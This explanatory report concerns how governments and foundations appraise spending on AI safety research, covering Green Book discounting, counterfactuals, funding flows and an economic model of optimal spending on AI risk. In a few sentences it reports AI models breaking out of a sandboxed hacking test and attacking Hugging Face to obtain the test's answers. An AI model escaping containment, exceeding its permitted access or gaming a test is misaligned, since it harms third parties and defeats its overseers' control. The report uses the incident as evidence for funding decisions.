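# Appraising public and philanthropic funding for AI safety research when its value lies in changing the pace of progress

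## The funding decision and the two ways of valuing it

AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems doing what their developers and users intend, and to test, monitor and stop those systems when they go wrong. Governments, charitable foundations and AI companies pay for it. Before funding a proposal, a public body or a careful foundation usually carries out an appraisal, which estimates the proposal's costs and benefits. Safety research is hard to appraise because much of its value depends on timing. A method for controlling a dangerous system does a great deal of good if it is ready when the system arrives, but much less if it comes three years later.

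Suppose a science ministry or a foundation has £10 million to commit. It could fund a safety research programme of perhaps twenty small teams, with no guarantee that any will succeed. Or it could fund something with a fairly well-known return. A ministry might choose a type of vaccination scheme that has worked before. A foundation might give the money to GiveWell, a US charity evaluator that directs donations to health and poverty programmes. In late 2025, GiveWell set its funding bar at eight times the benchmark it uses to compare programmes. It has ample room for the money, having committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026, according to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). What would the safety programme have to achieve to be a better use of the £10 million?

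### The terms of an appraisal

Most of the vocabulary for answering that question appears in *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual, which its departments must follow for significant spending. Discounting means scaling down future benefits and costs by a yearly rate, because people generally prefer to have benefits sooner and bear costs later. At the UK's standard rate of 3.5%, £1,000 arriving in five years is worth £842 today. Net present value is discounted benefits minus discounted costs, and the benefit-cost ratio is discounted benefits divided by discounted costs. If £10 million spent now yields £3 million a year for the next five years, the discounted benefits are about £13.5 million, the net present value is £3.5 million and the ratio is 1.35.

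Some projects save lives, and appraisers need to value that benefit in money too. The value of a statistical life is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If people will pay £20 to lower their risk by one in 100,000, the value is £2 million. The UK government calls this the value of a prevented fatality, and stresses that it is a price for a small change in risk, not for anyone's life.

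The counterfactual is what would have happened without the funding, including what others would have paid for. Outcomes that would have happened anyway are deadweight, and additionality is what remains. If half of the £3 million a year in the example would have come anyway, the additional benefits fall to £6.8 million and the ratio to 0.68, so the project's benefits no longer cover its costs. The UK government warns officials that overstating the costs and risks of carrying on as before makes intervention look too attractive, and that understating them makes it look less attractive than it is. Carrying on as before is fairly easy to picture for a road scheme, but for AI it requires forecasting what a fast-moving industry, and everyone else who funds research on it, would have done.

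### Three ways research can change the frontier

The capability-safety frontier is the highest level of safety that developers could attain at each level of capability, using the methods they know at the time. It probably slopes downwards, because more capable systems are harder to check and contain with existing tools. Developers can fall below the frontier by skipping precautions they know about, so a higher frontier makes greater safety possible but does not guarantee it.

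Research can raise the frontier in three ways, which are easier to distinguish on an invented scale. Suppose the best attainable safety for some class of system rises by 2 points a year without new funding.

- **A one-off gain.** A team finds a monitoring technique that nobody else would have found, worth 3 points. The frontier then goes on rising at its old pace, 3 points above where it would have been, for as long as the technique stays useful.
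- **An earlier arrival.** Somebody else would have found the same technique two years later. The frontier is 3 points higher for those two years, and after that it is exactly where it would have been anyway. This is acceleration in the plain sense of bringing a result forward.
- **A lasting rise in the rate of progress.** The money trains researchers or builds shared test environments that make later work quicker, and the yearly rise goes from 2 points to 2.2. After one year the difference is a barely visible 0.2 points. After ten years it is 2 points, and still growing.

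Summed over ten years, the extra points come to 30 for the one-off gain, about 10 for the faster rate and 6 for the earlier arrival. Over thirty years, the one-off gain and the faster rate both total 90, while the earlier arrival still totals 6. By this measure, spending money to bring a result forward looks like poor value.

A point of safety is worth more in some years than in others, but the count treats every year the same. Its value depends on whether it falls in the exposed window, the time between the arrival of a dangerous capability and the arrival of the method that makes it safe. *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 that happened in such a window. OpenAI announced that two of its models, during a test of their hacking skills, had broken out of an environment with no internet access. The models then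 attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get the test's solutions. The attack lasted several days, and nobody at OpenAI had directed it. The models were already capable of such an attack, but there was no dependable way to contain them. Getting a safety method two years earlier during a window like that may be worth more than decades of extra safety at a time when little was going to go wrong.

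But some safety research also makes systems more capable, which brings forward the start of the window, when the dangerous capability arrives. If the research brings that date forward by more than it brings forward the safety method, the window gets longer.

### What each test holds fixed

A static allocative test compares the value of spending the £10 million on safety research with the value of its next best use. It takes the path of technology as given, so economic growth and the arrival dates of capabilities and safety methods stay as forecast. A dynamic test estimates how far the money changes the timing, speed or direction of technology and puts a value on that change, called the project's dynamic return.

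There are good reasons for the static habit of holding the rest of the world fixed. The UK government tells officials to leave changes in gross domestic product (GDP) out of the comparison between options, because most proposals are too small to move the economy perceptibly and credible estimates of the difference are seldom possible. Similarly, within programmes, officials choosing a signalling system for a new railway don't have to justify the railway. This is sensible for signals. Holding the rest of the world fixed does no harm when the project could never have changed it, and the GDP rule stops the promoters of every road scheme from counting part of national growth as a benefit.

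The same habit can understate or overstate the benefit of safety research. Suppose funding brings a method's arrival forward from 2032 to 2030. An appraiser who compares the worlds with and without the funding in 2036 finds the method in use in both and records no additional benefit. One who compares the funded world with a world in which the method never arrives credits the programme with every harm the method prevents from 2030 onwards. The actual benefit is the two years of protection between 2030 and 2032. Ordinary cost-benefit arithmetic can produce that answer, but only if the analyst forecasts the arrival date both with and without the funding, which makes the test dynamic.

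In a simple dynamic test, the appraiser still takes as given the size of the harm, its hazard (the probability per year that it occurs, given that it has not occurred yet) and the pace at which AI companies release new systems. The assumption about pace is the weakest, since a company with better safety methods may release its next model sooner. The evidence for a dynamic test is also thinner. Coefficient Giving, a large US philanthropic funder, has published a dynamic model for a different subject, *What Is Progress Worth?*, with a calculator that converts a policy's effect on economic growth into social value. Official statistics exist for economic growth but not for the capability-safety frontier.

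The UK government allows officials to compare benefit-cost ratios only between options that serve the same objective, and tells them not to reject a proposal merely because its ratio falls below some threshold. So a British ministry could not decide whether to spend its £10 million on safety research or vaccination by comparing their ratios, even if it trusted both. Ministers make that choice earlier, when they set the objectives. A foundation has no such rule and must compare causes directly whenever it divides its budget among them.

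### Why markets underfund it, and where they may not

Why should taxpayers or donors pay at all, when AI companies have money and researchers of their own?

Part of the answer is that safety knowledge is close to a public good, something nobody can stop others from using and which one person's use does not use up. Flood defences are a standard example. If a company publishes a technique for detecting deception in an AI model, it bears the whole cost of the research, while its rivals can use the technique without paying. A developer also has less reason to spend on safety when the harm falls on outsiders, as in the July incident, when Hugging Face suffered an intrusion from a test that OpenAI ran. Even if an accident could hurt millions of people who aren't its customers, the developer can lose no more than the company itself, so it has reason to spend on prevention only what that smaller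 loss justifies.

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* lists more specific gaps. Understanding why models develop unexpected abilities takes costly basic research with little immediate commercial return. Defending AI infrastructure against hostile states takes years, and companies may fail to coordinate on it without a clear sign of demand. When many AI agents interact and something breaks, it may be unclear who is liable, so nobody has much reason to prevent it. Americans for Responsible Innovation put more weight on competition, arguing that market pressure, rivalry between executives and geopolitics push companies towards building more advanced models first.

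But a good deal of safety is product quality, since few customers want an agent that ignores instructions. The Federation of American Scientists memo acknowledges that companies have every incentive to fix failures that hurt their own earnings, such as a chatbot that treats customers badly or a self-driving car that crashes, and that they need security to sell to regulated industries. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, now leads the resilience programme at the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that holds a large stake in the company. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that AI companies already invest "substantial resources" in model safety, but still wants independent institutions to evaluate the models and more public work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to follow human intent.

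These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different research. A project to make a commercial chatbot refuse fewer harmless questions is probably deadweight, since a company would have paid for it within months, but a project on how thousands of agents from different companies might fail together probably isn't. Many projects fall between these two, including much of the work on making models obey their instructions. A company would do that research eventually, and public money gets it done sooner or published openly. An appraiser therefore has to judge project by project whether the funding is deadweight. The memo and the advocacy piece are both arguments for federal spending, and neither measures how far private funding falls short. Market failure is a reason for a funder to consider safety research, but it doesn't establish how large the return would be.

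### Who pays now

Philanthropic funding has grown very fast. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on course for 2026, of which $352 million went out in August alone. Berger (2026), the organisation's chief executive, reports just over $1 billion of giving across all causes in 2025, so this work took about a third of it. The category is wider than research, since fieldbuilding means spending on people and institutions as well as on experiments. It includes $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Some of the sums cover several years, such as more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab.

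Public programmes are much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and the fund had reached £27 million when the institute announced the first 60 grants, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The programme had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. *Our priority research areas* defines its scope narrowly, as ways of preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions or of designing systems that do not attempt them. Only part of the money is public. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several foundations and the Canadian and Australian governments. Adding up separate totals for government, company and foundation funding will therefore count some of the money twice. The programme is also not a steady annual flow.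 The institute had planned a further round for summer 2026, but its page *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants.

American federal spending is harder to measure because agencies fund safety under broader headings. For *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists hand-sorted a random sample of 500 grants from the National Science Foundation's computer science directorate from 2018 to 2022. About 10 to 15% of the directorate's AI money went to "trustworthy AI", which includes fairness and privacy. These are important but have little to do with containing a dangerous system. Robustness, the category closest to safety as used here, received about 6%, and interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs, about 2%. These shares are only a rough historical guide, because the sorting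 relied on abstracts and personal judgement and the period ends before the recent surge in AI.

The gap between headline funding and research budget is widest at the OpenAI Foundation. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor, says he expects it to invest at least $1 billion within a year and that it has promised $25 billion in the longer run for curing diseases and AI resilience. But the $1 billion covers four programmes, including AI resilience, which itself covers model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba reports more than $130 million of resilience grants nearing completion, without giving model safety's share. The foundation defines model safety fairly strictly, as technical work on testing, interpreting, aligning and controlling models, in the job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*. Its assets are an even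 worse guide to its research spending. Its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, yet its grants that year came to about $41 million, according to a New York Times report that Slashdot quotes in *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of that funded no safety research, because $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

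The main unknown is how much companies spend on safety research inside their own laboratories. Zaremba gives no figure for those "substantial resources", and any figure would depend on whether a company counted work such as training its chatbot to be polite. OpenAI explains its grant to the Alignment Project as support for independent researchers whose approaches complement its own, so it at least claims that the outside work adds something.

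This changes what would probably happen without the ministry's £10 million. The sum would pay for about 22 grants of the Alignment Project's average size, more than a third of that programme, but it is little more than 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. A strong proposal that the ministry turns down may well find another backer quickly. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. If another backer would step in that fast, a grant from the ministry would bring the work forward only by weeks. But Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on its growth, and expects to keep refusing good proposals. A funder is therefore likely to achieve higher additionality by finding and assessing projects that the large foundations have no time to examine than by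 adding money to projects they already support.

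## What government appraisal rules do with long-run and transformational projects

A British ministry that wants to spend its £10 million on safety research must appraise the proposal under the Green Book, which HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, revised twice in 2026. The February edition changed the advice on benefit-cost ratios, and the October update changed the discount rate. Both revisions followed complaints that the old rules worked badly for projects with large and distant effects, so they are a fair test of how far ordinary appraisal can accommodate safety research.

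### A safety programme in the Green Book

In a UK government appraisal, officials set out why the government should act, draw up a long list of options, analyse a shortlist in detail and then pick the option that offers the best value for money. The shortlist always includes business as usual, the continuation of current arrangements, as the benchmark for the other options.

A safety programme runs into difficulty at the first step, because its objectives must be specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-limited. "Raise the capability-safety frontier" fails because nobody measures the frontier. "Publish by the end of 2029 a containment method that no leading model can break in independent tests" would probably pass. But the research may not succeed, and before the detailed analysis begins, officials must drop any option that does not achieve the objectives. It is less risky to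 promise outputs, such as researchers trained or test environments built, but a programme can deliver all of those without bringing any safety method forward.

The detailed analysis takes one of two forms. Social cost-benefit analysis puts money values on both benefits and costs, and the UK government recommends it for comparing shortlisted options. Where officials can't value the benefits in money, they use social cost-effectiveness analysis, which values only the costs that way and can report a cost per unit of benefit. Suppose the ministry expects a round of small grants to bring a containment method forward by five months on average, and a shared test environment to bring it forward by eight. If the whole round and the test environment cost £10 million each, a month of acceleration costs £2 million through the grants and £1.25 million through the test environment. The ministry can rank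 the two without putting a value on a month of protection, but it can't tell whether either is worth buying.

A proposal with a low benefit-cost ratio can still be approved. The UK government defines value for money as a balanced judgement that also considers benefits that can't be priced, risks, the cost to the public purse, and who gains and loses. *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists over-emphasis on the ratio among the faults HM Treasury set out to correct. The broad definition of value for money suits safety research, because the benefits that can be priced may be the smaller part. A programme with a ratio of 0.7 returns 70p of priced benefits for each pound of cost, and it could go ahead if ministers thought an unpriced gain in national security was worth at least the other 30p. The decision would then rest on that judgement, and promoters of any other scheme with benefits they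 can't price can ask for the same treatment.

Officials must also correct for optimism bias, the proven tendency of appraisals to expect better results than projects deliver. They raise the estimated costs and durations and lower the estimated benefits. A road that opens 18 months late loses only about 4% of the present value of its benefits at a 3% discount rate, because the same benefits just start later. A project loses far more of its value to a delay when its whole benefit is acceleration. In the earlier example, funding would bring a method forward from 2032 to 2030. If the funded team slips by 18 months and everyone else keeps to schedule, three-quarters of that benefit is lost. Everyone else may slip too, so officials need to correct both the 2030 and 2032 dates.

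The Green Book's definition of social value may count against the programme more than any of this. It includes only value to residents of the United Kingdom, who make up less than 1% of the world's people. If a safety method protects everybody about equally, a ministry that follows the rule counts less than £1 of every £100 of benefit but all of the cost. A programme that returns £50 worldwide for every pound spent then fails to break even for Britain, while a foundation can count the whole £50. The gap narrows if British infrastructure is especially exposed, or if British money draws in foreign money, as happened when the Canadian and Australian governments joined the Alignment Project. Still, the rule creates the same problem for governments that keeps companies from paying for safety, because each government counts only its own share of a benefit that all of them receive.

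### The discount rate before and after the 2026 review

HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) concluded that a new look at the discount rate would help to give transformational projects a fair assessment. The Treasury gave the job to two economists, Mark Freeman of the University of York and Ben Groom of the University of Exeter. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, kept the existing formula, the Ramsey rule, and changed most of the numbers in it:

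r = δ + μg + L

Here r is the discount rate, δ is pure time preference (the extra weight people give to having something now), and L is an allowance for risk. The term g is expected yearly growth in consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value to people as they get richer. The formula multiplies them because growth makes future people richer, so an extra pound matters less to them. If μ is 1, an extra pound is worth twice as much to somebody with half the income, and if μ is 1.25, it is worth 2.4 times as much.

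| Term | Before the review | Freeman and Groom's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Falling value of an extra pound (μ) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth in consumption per person (g) | 2% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Rate before the allowance for risk | 2.5% | 1.875%, rounded up to 2% |
| Allowance for risk (L) | 1% | 1% for standard projects, −0.5% for social insurance projects |
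| Discount rate | 3.5% | 3% for standard projects, 1.5% for social insurance projects |

The old growth figure was the British average from 1949 to 1999, and growth has been slower since. Freeman and Groom rounded 1.875% up to 2% because inflation-linked government bonds yield slightly over 2% and their survey of experts and foreign guidelines pointed to a similar figure. The allowance for risk rests even more on judgement. Their welfare model supports about 0.5%, evidence from financial markets suggests 1.9%, and survey responses were near 1%, the figure they chose.

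For appraising protection against catastrophe, the change in what L means is more interesting. In the old guidance, L combined existential risk, people's risk of dying and the risk of a project becoming obsolete, in unspecified proportions, so a higher risk of catastrophe made future benefits count for less. This treats the risk of catastrophe as fixed, which is awkward for a project meant to reduce it. Freeman and Groom reverse the effect for a benefit that is sure to arrive. Such a benefit could be badly needed because society might be much poorer in future, so the possibility of disaster now lowers the rate at which officials discount it.

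Under these rules, officials should also account for obsolescence when they estimate benefits. If newer models will defeat a monitoring technique after four years, for example, the appraiser would stop counting its benefits then, rather than reduce them slightly every year indefinitely.

HM Treasury had kept the right to decide which of the review's recommendations to accept. EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026) reports that the Treasury updated the Green Book's approach to discounting on 28 October 2026 and published a 19-page response to the review the same day. According to the University of York (2026), ministers cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, promised to review it every five years, and accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, leaving three not accepted. These figures don't settle whether the 1.5% rate for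 social insurance projects is now official policy, so it is safer to treat it as a recommendation. Under Freeman and Groom's design, a ministry would need the Treasury's consent to use that rate in any case.

### How much the rate matters

The value today of £100 of benefit depends on both the rate and the wait:

| £100 arriving in | Old standard rate (3.5%) | New standard rate (3%) | Recommended social insurance rate (1.5%) |
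|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | £90 | £92 | £96 |
| 10 years | £71 | £74 | £86 |
| 30 years | £36 | £41 | £64 |
| 100 years | £5 | £8 | £34 |

The figures for 100 years use rates that fall over time. Freeman and Groom would lower the standard rate to 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and to 2.25% after that, and the social insurance rate to 1% and then 0.75%. They would do this because growth is uncertain and the British economy might settle into a long period of slower growth. They estimated how likely that is from consumption records going back to 1830. Beyond 125 years they would stop using fixed rates, because a small error in the rate compounds into a large error in the result.

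The choice of discount rate makes little difference when the harm is expected soon. Suppose an AI accident that would cost Britain £5 billion has a hazard of 2% a year, so the expected loss is £100 million a year. The £10 million programme has a one in ten chance of bringing the protective method forward from 2032 to 2030, so its expected saving is £10 million in 2030 and another £10 million in 2031. Discounted to 2026, its benefit-cost ratio is 1.71 at the old rate of 3.5%, 1.75 at 3% and 1.87 at 1.5%. If the chance of success is one in twenty, the ratio falls to 0.88 at 3% and is still below one at 1.5%. A ministry that expects dangerous systems within a decade should therefore concentrate on estimating the hazard and the chance of success, and spend very little time on the discount rate. The rate becomes the main factor only when the harm is a generation or more away.

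CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, wanted a bigger cut. It recommends a pure time preference of zero, which would lower the new standard rate to 2.5% and make £100 in 30 years worth £48 today instead of £41. Freeman and Groom accept that zero is plausible, but they found little good evidence on the question and left the figure unchanged. They want officials to show undiscounted benefits year by year so that ministers can openly debate fairness between generations. They also want officials to stop testing projects at several different rates, because they think the Treasury should have one view of social welfare and state it.

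Officials have discounted lives and health at a separate rate of 1.5%. Freeman and Groom would abolish that rate and have officials convert health benefits into money year by year, using a value that rises with incomes. If that value grows by 2% a year and is discounted at the 3% rate, a health benefit 30 years away counts for about 75% of the same benefit today, compared with 64% under the separate health rate. The case for funding safety research would therefore lose much less to discounting if it rested mainly on lives saved than if it rested on property damage avoided.

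American practice has been less stable. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the rules in Circular A-94 for federal spending and Circular A-4 for regulation. OMB's *Circular A-94 Appendix D* (2023) started from a risk-free rate of 2%, based on 30 years of yields on government debt, and added a premium for risk, much as Freeman and Groom do. OMB (2023) also called for the rate for regulatory analysis to be updated every three years. But an executive order in January 2025 directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version of A-4 and bring back the 2003 one, which uses rates of 3% and 7%. At 7%, $100 in 30 years is worth $13 today. The 2023 figures therefore no longer apply to regulation, and a research agency would need to confirm which edition of A-94 binds it before using them for a grant.

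### Safety research as social insurance

Freeman and Groom reserve the 1.5% rate for projects that protect society against severe shocks and deliver most of their benefits while the shock lasts. Their examples are pandemic preparedness, measures to avert the largest terrorist attacks and protection in wartime. People are much poorer than usual in the few years when such shocks occur, so each pound of benefit is worth more to them then.

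Some safety research fits this description well. Methods for containing a model that can attack power grids, or for shutting down thousands of out-of-control agents, would have little use in ordinary times. Both resemble counter-terrorism, where success also means that nothing happens. Work on making commercial agents follow instructions doesn't fit, because it is useful every working day, and most useful in a boom, when more firms use agents. The reviewers' case for the low rate applies where benefits come "overwhelmingly" in bad times. A ministry with a mixed programme would have to split it in two, or show that protection against disaster makes up nearly all of its value.

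The right allowance for risk is harder to determine for AI safety than for pandemics. It depends on a project's beta, the extent to which its benefits rise and fall with society's total consumption. Benefits that come in bad times have a negative beta and should be discounted at a lower rate. A pandemic can strike in any year and lowers consumption when it does. Dangerous AI is most likely to arrive once AI has become very capable, which may also have made the world richer. Suppose AI has raised consumption 40% above today's level when an accident wipes out a fifth of it. People are still 12% better off than they are now. A method that prevents the accident pays off in a rich world, so its beta may be positive, and the correct rate would then be 3% or higher.

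So the insurance argument holds for harms severe enough to leave people poorer than if AI had never taken off, such as a long collapse of essential infrastructure or an engineered pandemic, but it is weak for moderate harms. Incidents like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face are good evidence that models can escape containment, but they are far too small to count as a national shock, so a funding proposal based on them would struggle to qualify for the 1.5% rate. A proposal based on catastrophe would qualify more easily, although there is much less evidence for the hazard.

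Freeman and Groom say that Britain lacks good evidence on the betas of public projects in general, and they would put the burden of proof on the department that wants an exception. In the example of the £5 billion accident, an exception would raise the benefit-cost ratio by about 7%, which is hardly enough to justify a dispute with the Treasury unless the harm is decades away.

### Projects that could change the economy itself

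For transformational projects, Freeman and Groom recommend explicit welfare analysis instead of a standard discount rate. Ordinary discounting starts from a forecast of growth in the whole economy, which these projects may alter. In outline, an analyst estimates how well off people would be over time with and without the project, converts both paths into wellbeing, and compares them.

The conversion matters because the harm from a loss grows faster than the loss itself. For a person who consumes £30,000 a year, using the reviewers' μ of 1.25, losing 1% (£300) lowers wellbeing by the equivalent of £302, with each pound valued at what a pound is worth to the person before the loss. An ordinary appraisal, which would record £300, is almost exactly right. Losing half (£15,000) does damage worth about £22,700, and losing 90% (£27,000) does damage worth about £93,000, more than three times what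 an ordinary appraisal would record. As the loss approaches everything the person consumes, the figure grows without limit, so this calculation is useless for human extinction. Economists who study that risk put a value on lives instead.

The discount rate also depends on expected growth. If AI raised growth in consumption per person from 1.5% to 5% a year, the reviewers' formula would give a standard rate of 7.25%, and £100 of benefit in ten years would be worth £50 today instead of £74 at 3%. An appraiser who assumes that AI will transform the economy when estimating the harm, but then discounts at 3%, is using inconsistent growth assumptions. Freeman and Groom found a milder form of this inconsistency in existing practice, with some departments forecasting benefits using growth rates that don't match the one in the discount rate. They advise the Treasury to revisit the rate early if growth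 forecasts change materially.

A £10 million programme would probably not get any of this analysis. The UK government expects appraisal effort to match a proposal's scale, cost, complexity and risk, and a macroeconomic study of twenty small research teams could use up a good part of their budget. The principle works for railways and power stations because projects with large effects generally have large budgets. Safety research is an exception because it is cheap but has a small chance of affecting something enormous.

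One way round this is to do the expensive analysis once, at a higher level. The Green Book recognises four levels (policies, portfolios, programmes and projects), and each takes its objectives from the level above. The science ministry could carry out a full welfare analysis of AI safety as a portfolio and set a value for getting a protective method one month earlier. Officials could then judge each programme by its cost per month gained, as in the comparison between grants and a test environment. The government already sets a standard price for carbon emissions for use in appraisals. A price for a month gained would be far more uncertain than the price of a tonne of carbon, and would go out of date whenever the forecast of AI progress changed. But the ministry would have to defend only one number in public, and its officials would not have to come up with a new one for each grant.

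### Whether cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool

Some economists think the problem goes beyond the discount rate. Rainer Kattel, Mariana Mazzucato and colleagues argue that cost-benefit analysis suits marginal changes, which leave the rest of the economy roughly as it was. A government that sets out to change the direction of technology is creating new industries and skills, and it is trying to change some of the prices and options that the analysis takes as given. Early solar subsidies, for example, bought very expensive electricity, and an appraisal that counted only the electricity would have rejected them. But they also paid for the factories and experience that made later panels cheap.

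In 2021 Jean-François Mercure and colleagues proposed an alternative they call risk-opportunity analysis. Analysts map how a policy could set off self-reinforcing changes, then weigh the risks against the opportunities without reducing them to a single net figure. *Shaping the future under uncertainty*, from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the professional body for British actuaries, raises a milder version of the same doubt. It asks whether tools built for incremental decisions are good enough for projects meant to bring about fundamental change.

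The criticism has some merit when applied to safety research. Most of the value of a shared test environment may come from the later work it speeds up, and an appraisal that counts only the findings from its first two years leaves that value out.

But an appraiser can go further and include the later gains in the sum, weighted by their probability and discounted like any other benefit. Freeman and Groom point out that any adjustment to the discount rate can be replaced by an adjustment to the expected benefits that gives the same present value. They prefer to make nearly all such adjustments to the benefits, where people can see them. The Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* similarly describes the recent reforms as a shift in emphasis and application that leaves the underlying method in place.

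Defenders of cost-benefit analysis also worry about what would replace it. Appraisals are already too optimistic even when officials have to put a figure on each benefit. Nothing limits which effects a map of self-reinforcing changes can include, and the promoter of a stadium can draw one as easily as the promoter of a research programme. An estimate of the expected speed-up can at least turn out to be wrong, and a reviewer can ask where it came from.

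The defenders seem to be right in principle, since an appraisal can include any real dynamic effect. But the critics are more convincing about what tends to happen in practice. An official who is working to a deadline and has no credible figure for a dynamic effect will be tempted to leave it out, which gives the same answer as estimating it at zero. For safety research, that could remove most of the estimated value.

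Risk-opportunity analysis would help most before any calculation begins. An analyst who maps the effects of better monitoring will notice that it may lead a company to release its next model sooner, an effect that a static test leaves out. To decide whether the earlier release reduces safety by more than the monitoring improves it, the ministry still needs estimates of both.

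## Economic models of how much to spend

Officials can use the Green Book to value a reduction in the chance of disaster, but they still have to decide how much the country should spend to achieve it. Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to work that out for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* He considers the risk that AI kills everyone, either because somebody uses it to design a virus or because humans lose control of a superintelligent system. He concludes that in most scenarios the United States could justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing that risk, even if Americans cared nothing for future generations. That is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026), or about 300 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety and security in 2026.

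### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger lies somewhere in the next two decades, people could spread the payment over that period at between 5% and 6% of GDP a year, which Jones rounds to 5%.

This figure is the value of removing the whole risk. A programme that removed a tenth of it would be worth a tenth as much, about 0.6% of GDP a year. The calculation doesn't show how much of the risk a real programme would remove.

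Jones considers 1% a cautious figure for the risk, because a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers produced median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The paper also uses Covid-19 as a benchmark. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home, when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones doesn't rely on this comparison, because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount to give up.

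### How the model works

One decision-maker stands in for the whole population and cares only about their own life. For a single period, ten years in the baseline, this person divides their income between consumption and mitigation, meaning spending that reduces the risk. At the end of the period humanity either dies out or survives, and the survivors never have to spend on the problem again. The decision-maker picks the level of mitigation that maximises

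u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where c + x = y

Here y is income, c is consumption, x is mitigation and δ(x) is the probability of extinction. V is the wellbeing the person can expect from the rest of their life, and β discounts it at about 1% a year.

The utility function, which converts consumption into wellbeing, is u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ). θ corresponds to μ in the British discount rate formula. Jones sets it at 2, whereas Freeman and Groom chose 1.25. The constant ū reflects how good it is simply to be alive. Jones values an average American's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption, which is $10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000.

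Spending lowers the risk according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

δ₀ is the risk with no spending, which is 1% in the baseline. φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, which Jones sets at half. N is the number of people paying, and α determines how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. Jones chooses α so that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the baseline risk from 1% to 0.75%.

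At the optimum, u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV. The last dollar of consumption that people give up costs them exactly as much wellbeing as the risk reduction it buys. Jones rearranges this into a product of three numbers:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × value of remaining life

The share of income that goes to mitigation is s, and η is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%. With deliberately low values of 0.01 for η, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the product is 1.8%. Solving the full model gives much larger figures:

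| Case | Optimal spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
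| Value of life is $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Value of life is $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The high value of life accounts for most of this. Optimal spending is highest when the money is moderately effective, and lower when it works badly (7.2%) or very well (12.5%). If it works badly, spending a lot isn't worthwhile, and if it works very well, a smaller budget is enough. So a large optimal budget doesn't mean that each dollar does a lot of good.

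The optimum can also be zero, which happens when ξ × T × WTP is less than 1. Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, T is the length of the period in years, and WTP is what people would pay, in years of GDP, to eliminate the removable risk. In the baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If mitigation were five times less effective, or the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the optimum would be zero.

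Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including a risk from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. Letting the risk range up to 10% alone raised the average from 8.1% to 20.7%, and counting one future generation alone raised it to 18.4%.

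### Counting the cost over the whole decade

The baseline result is internally inconsistent. People give up 15.8% of GDP for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP, to reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones lowers the value of remaining life to roughly 120 years of consumption, because an average person has fewer years left to lose by the end of the decade. At that value, the reduction in risk is worth only 0.4 years of GDP, about a quarter of what people spend. In the simple arithmetic, even removing the full 1% risk is worth only about 1.2 years of GDP, which is still less than they spend.

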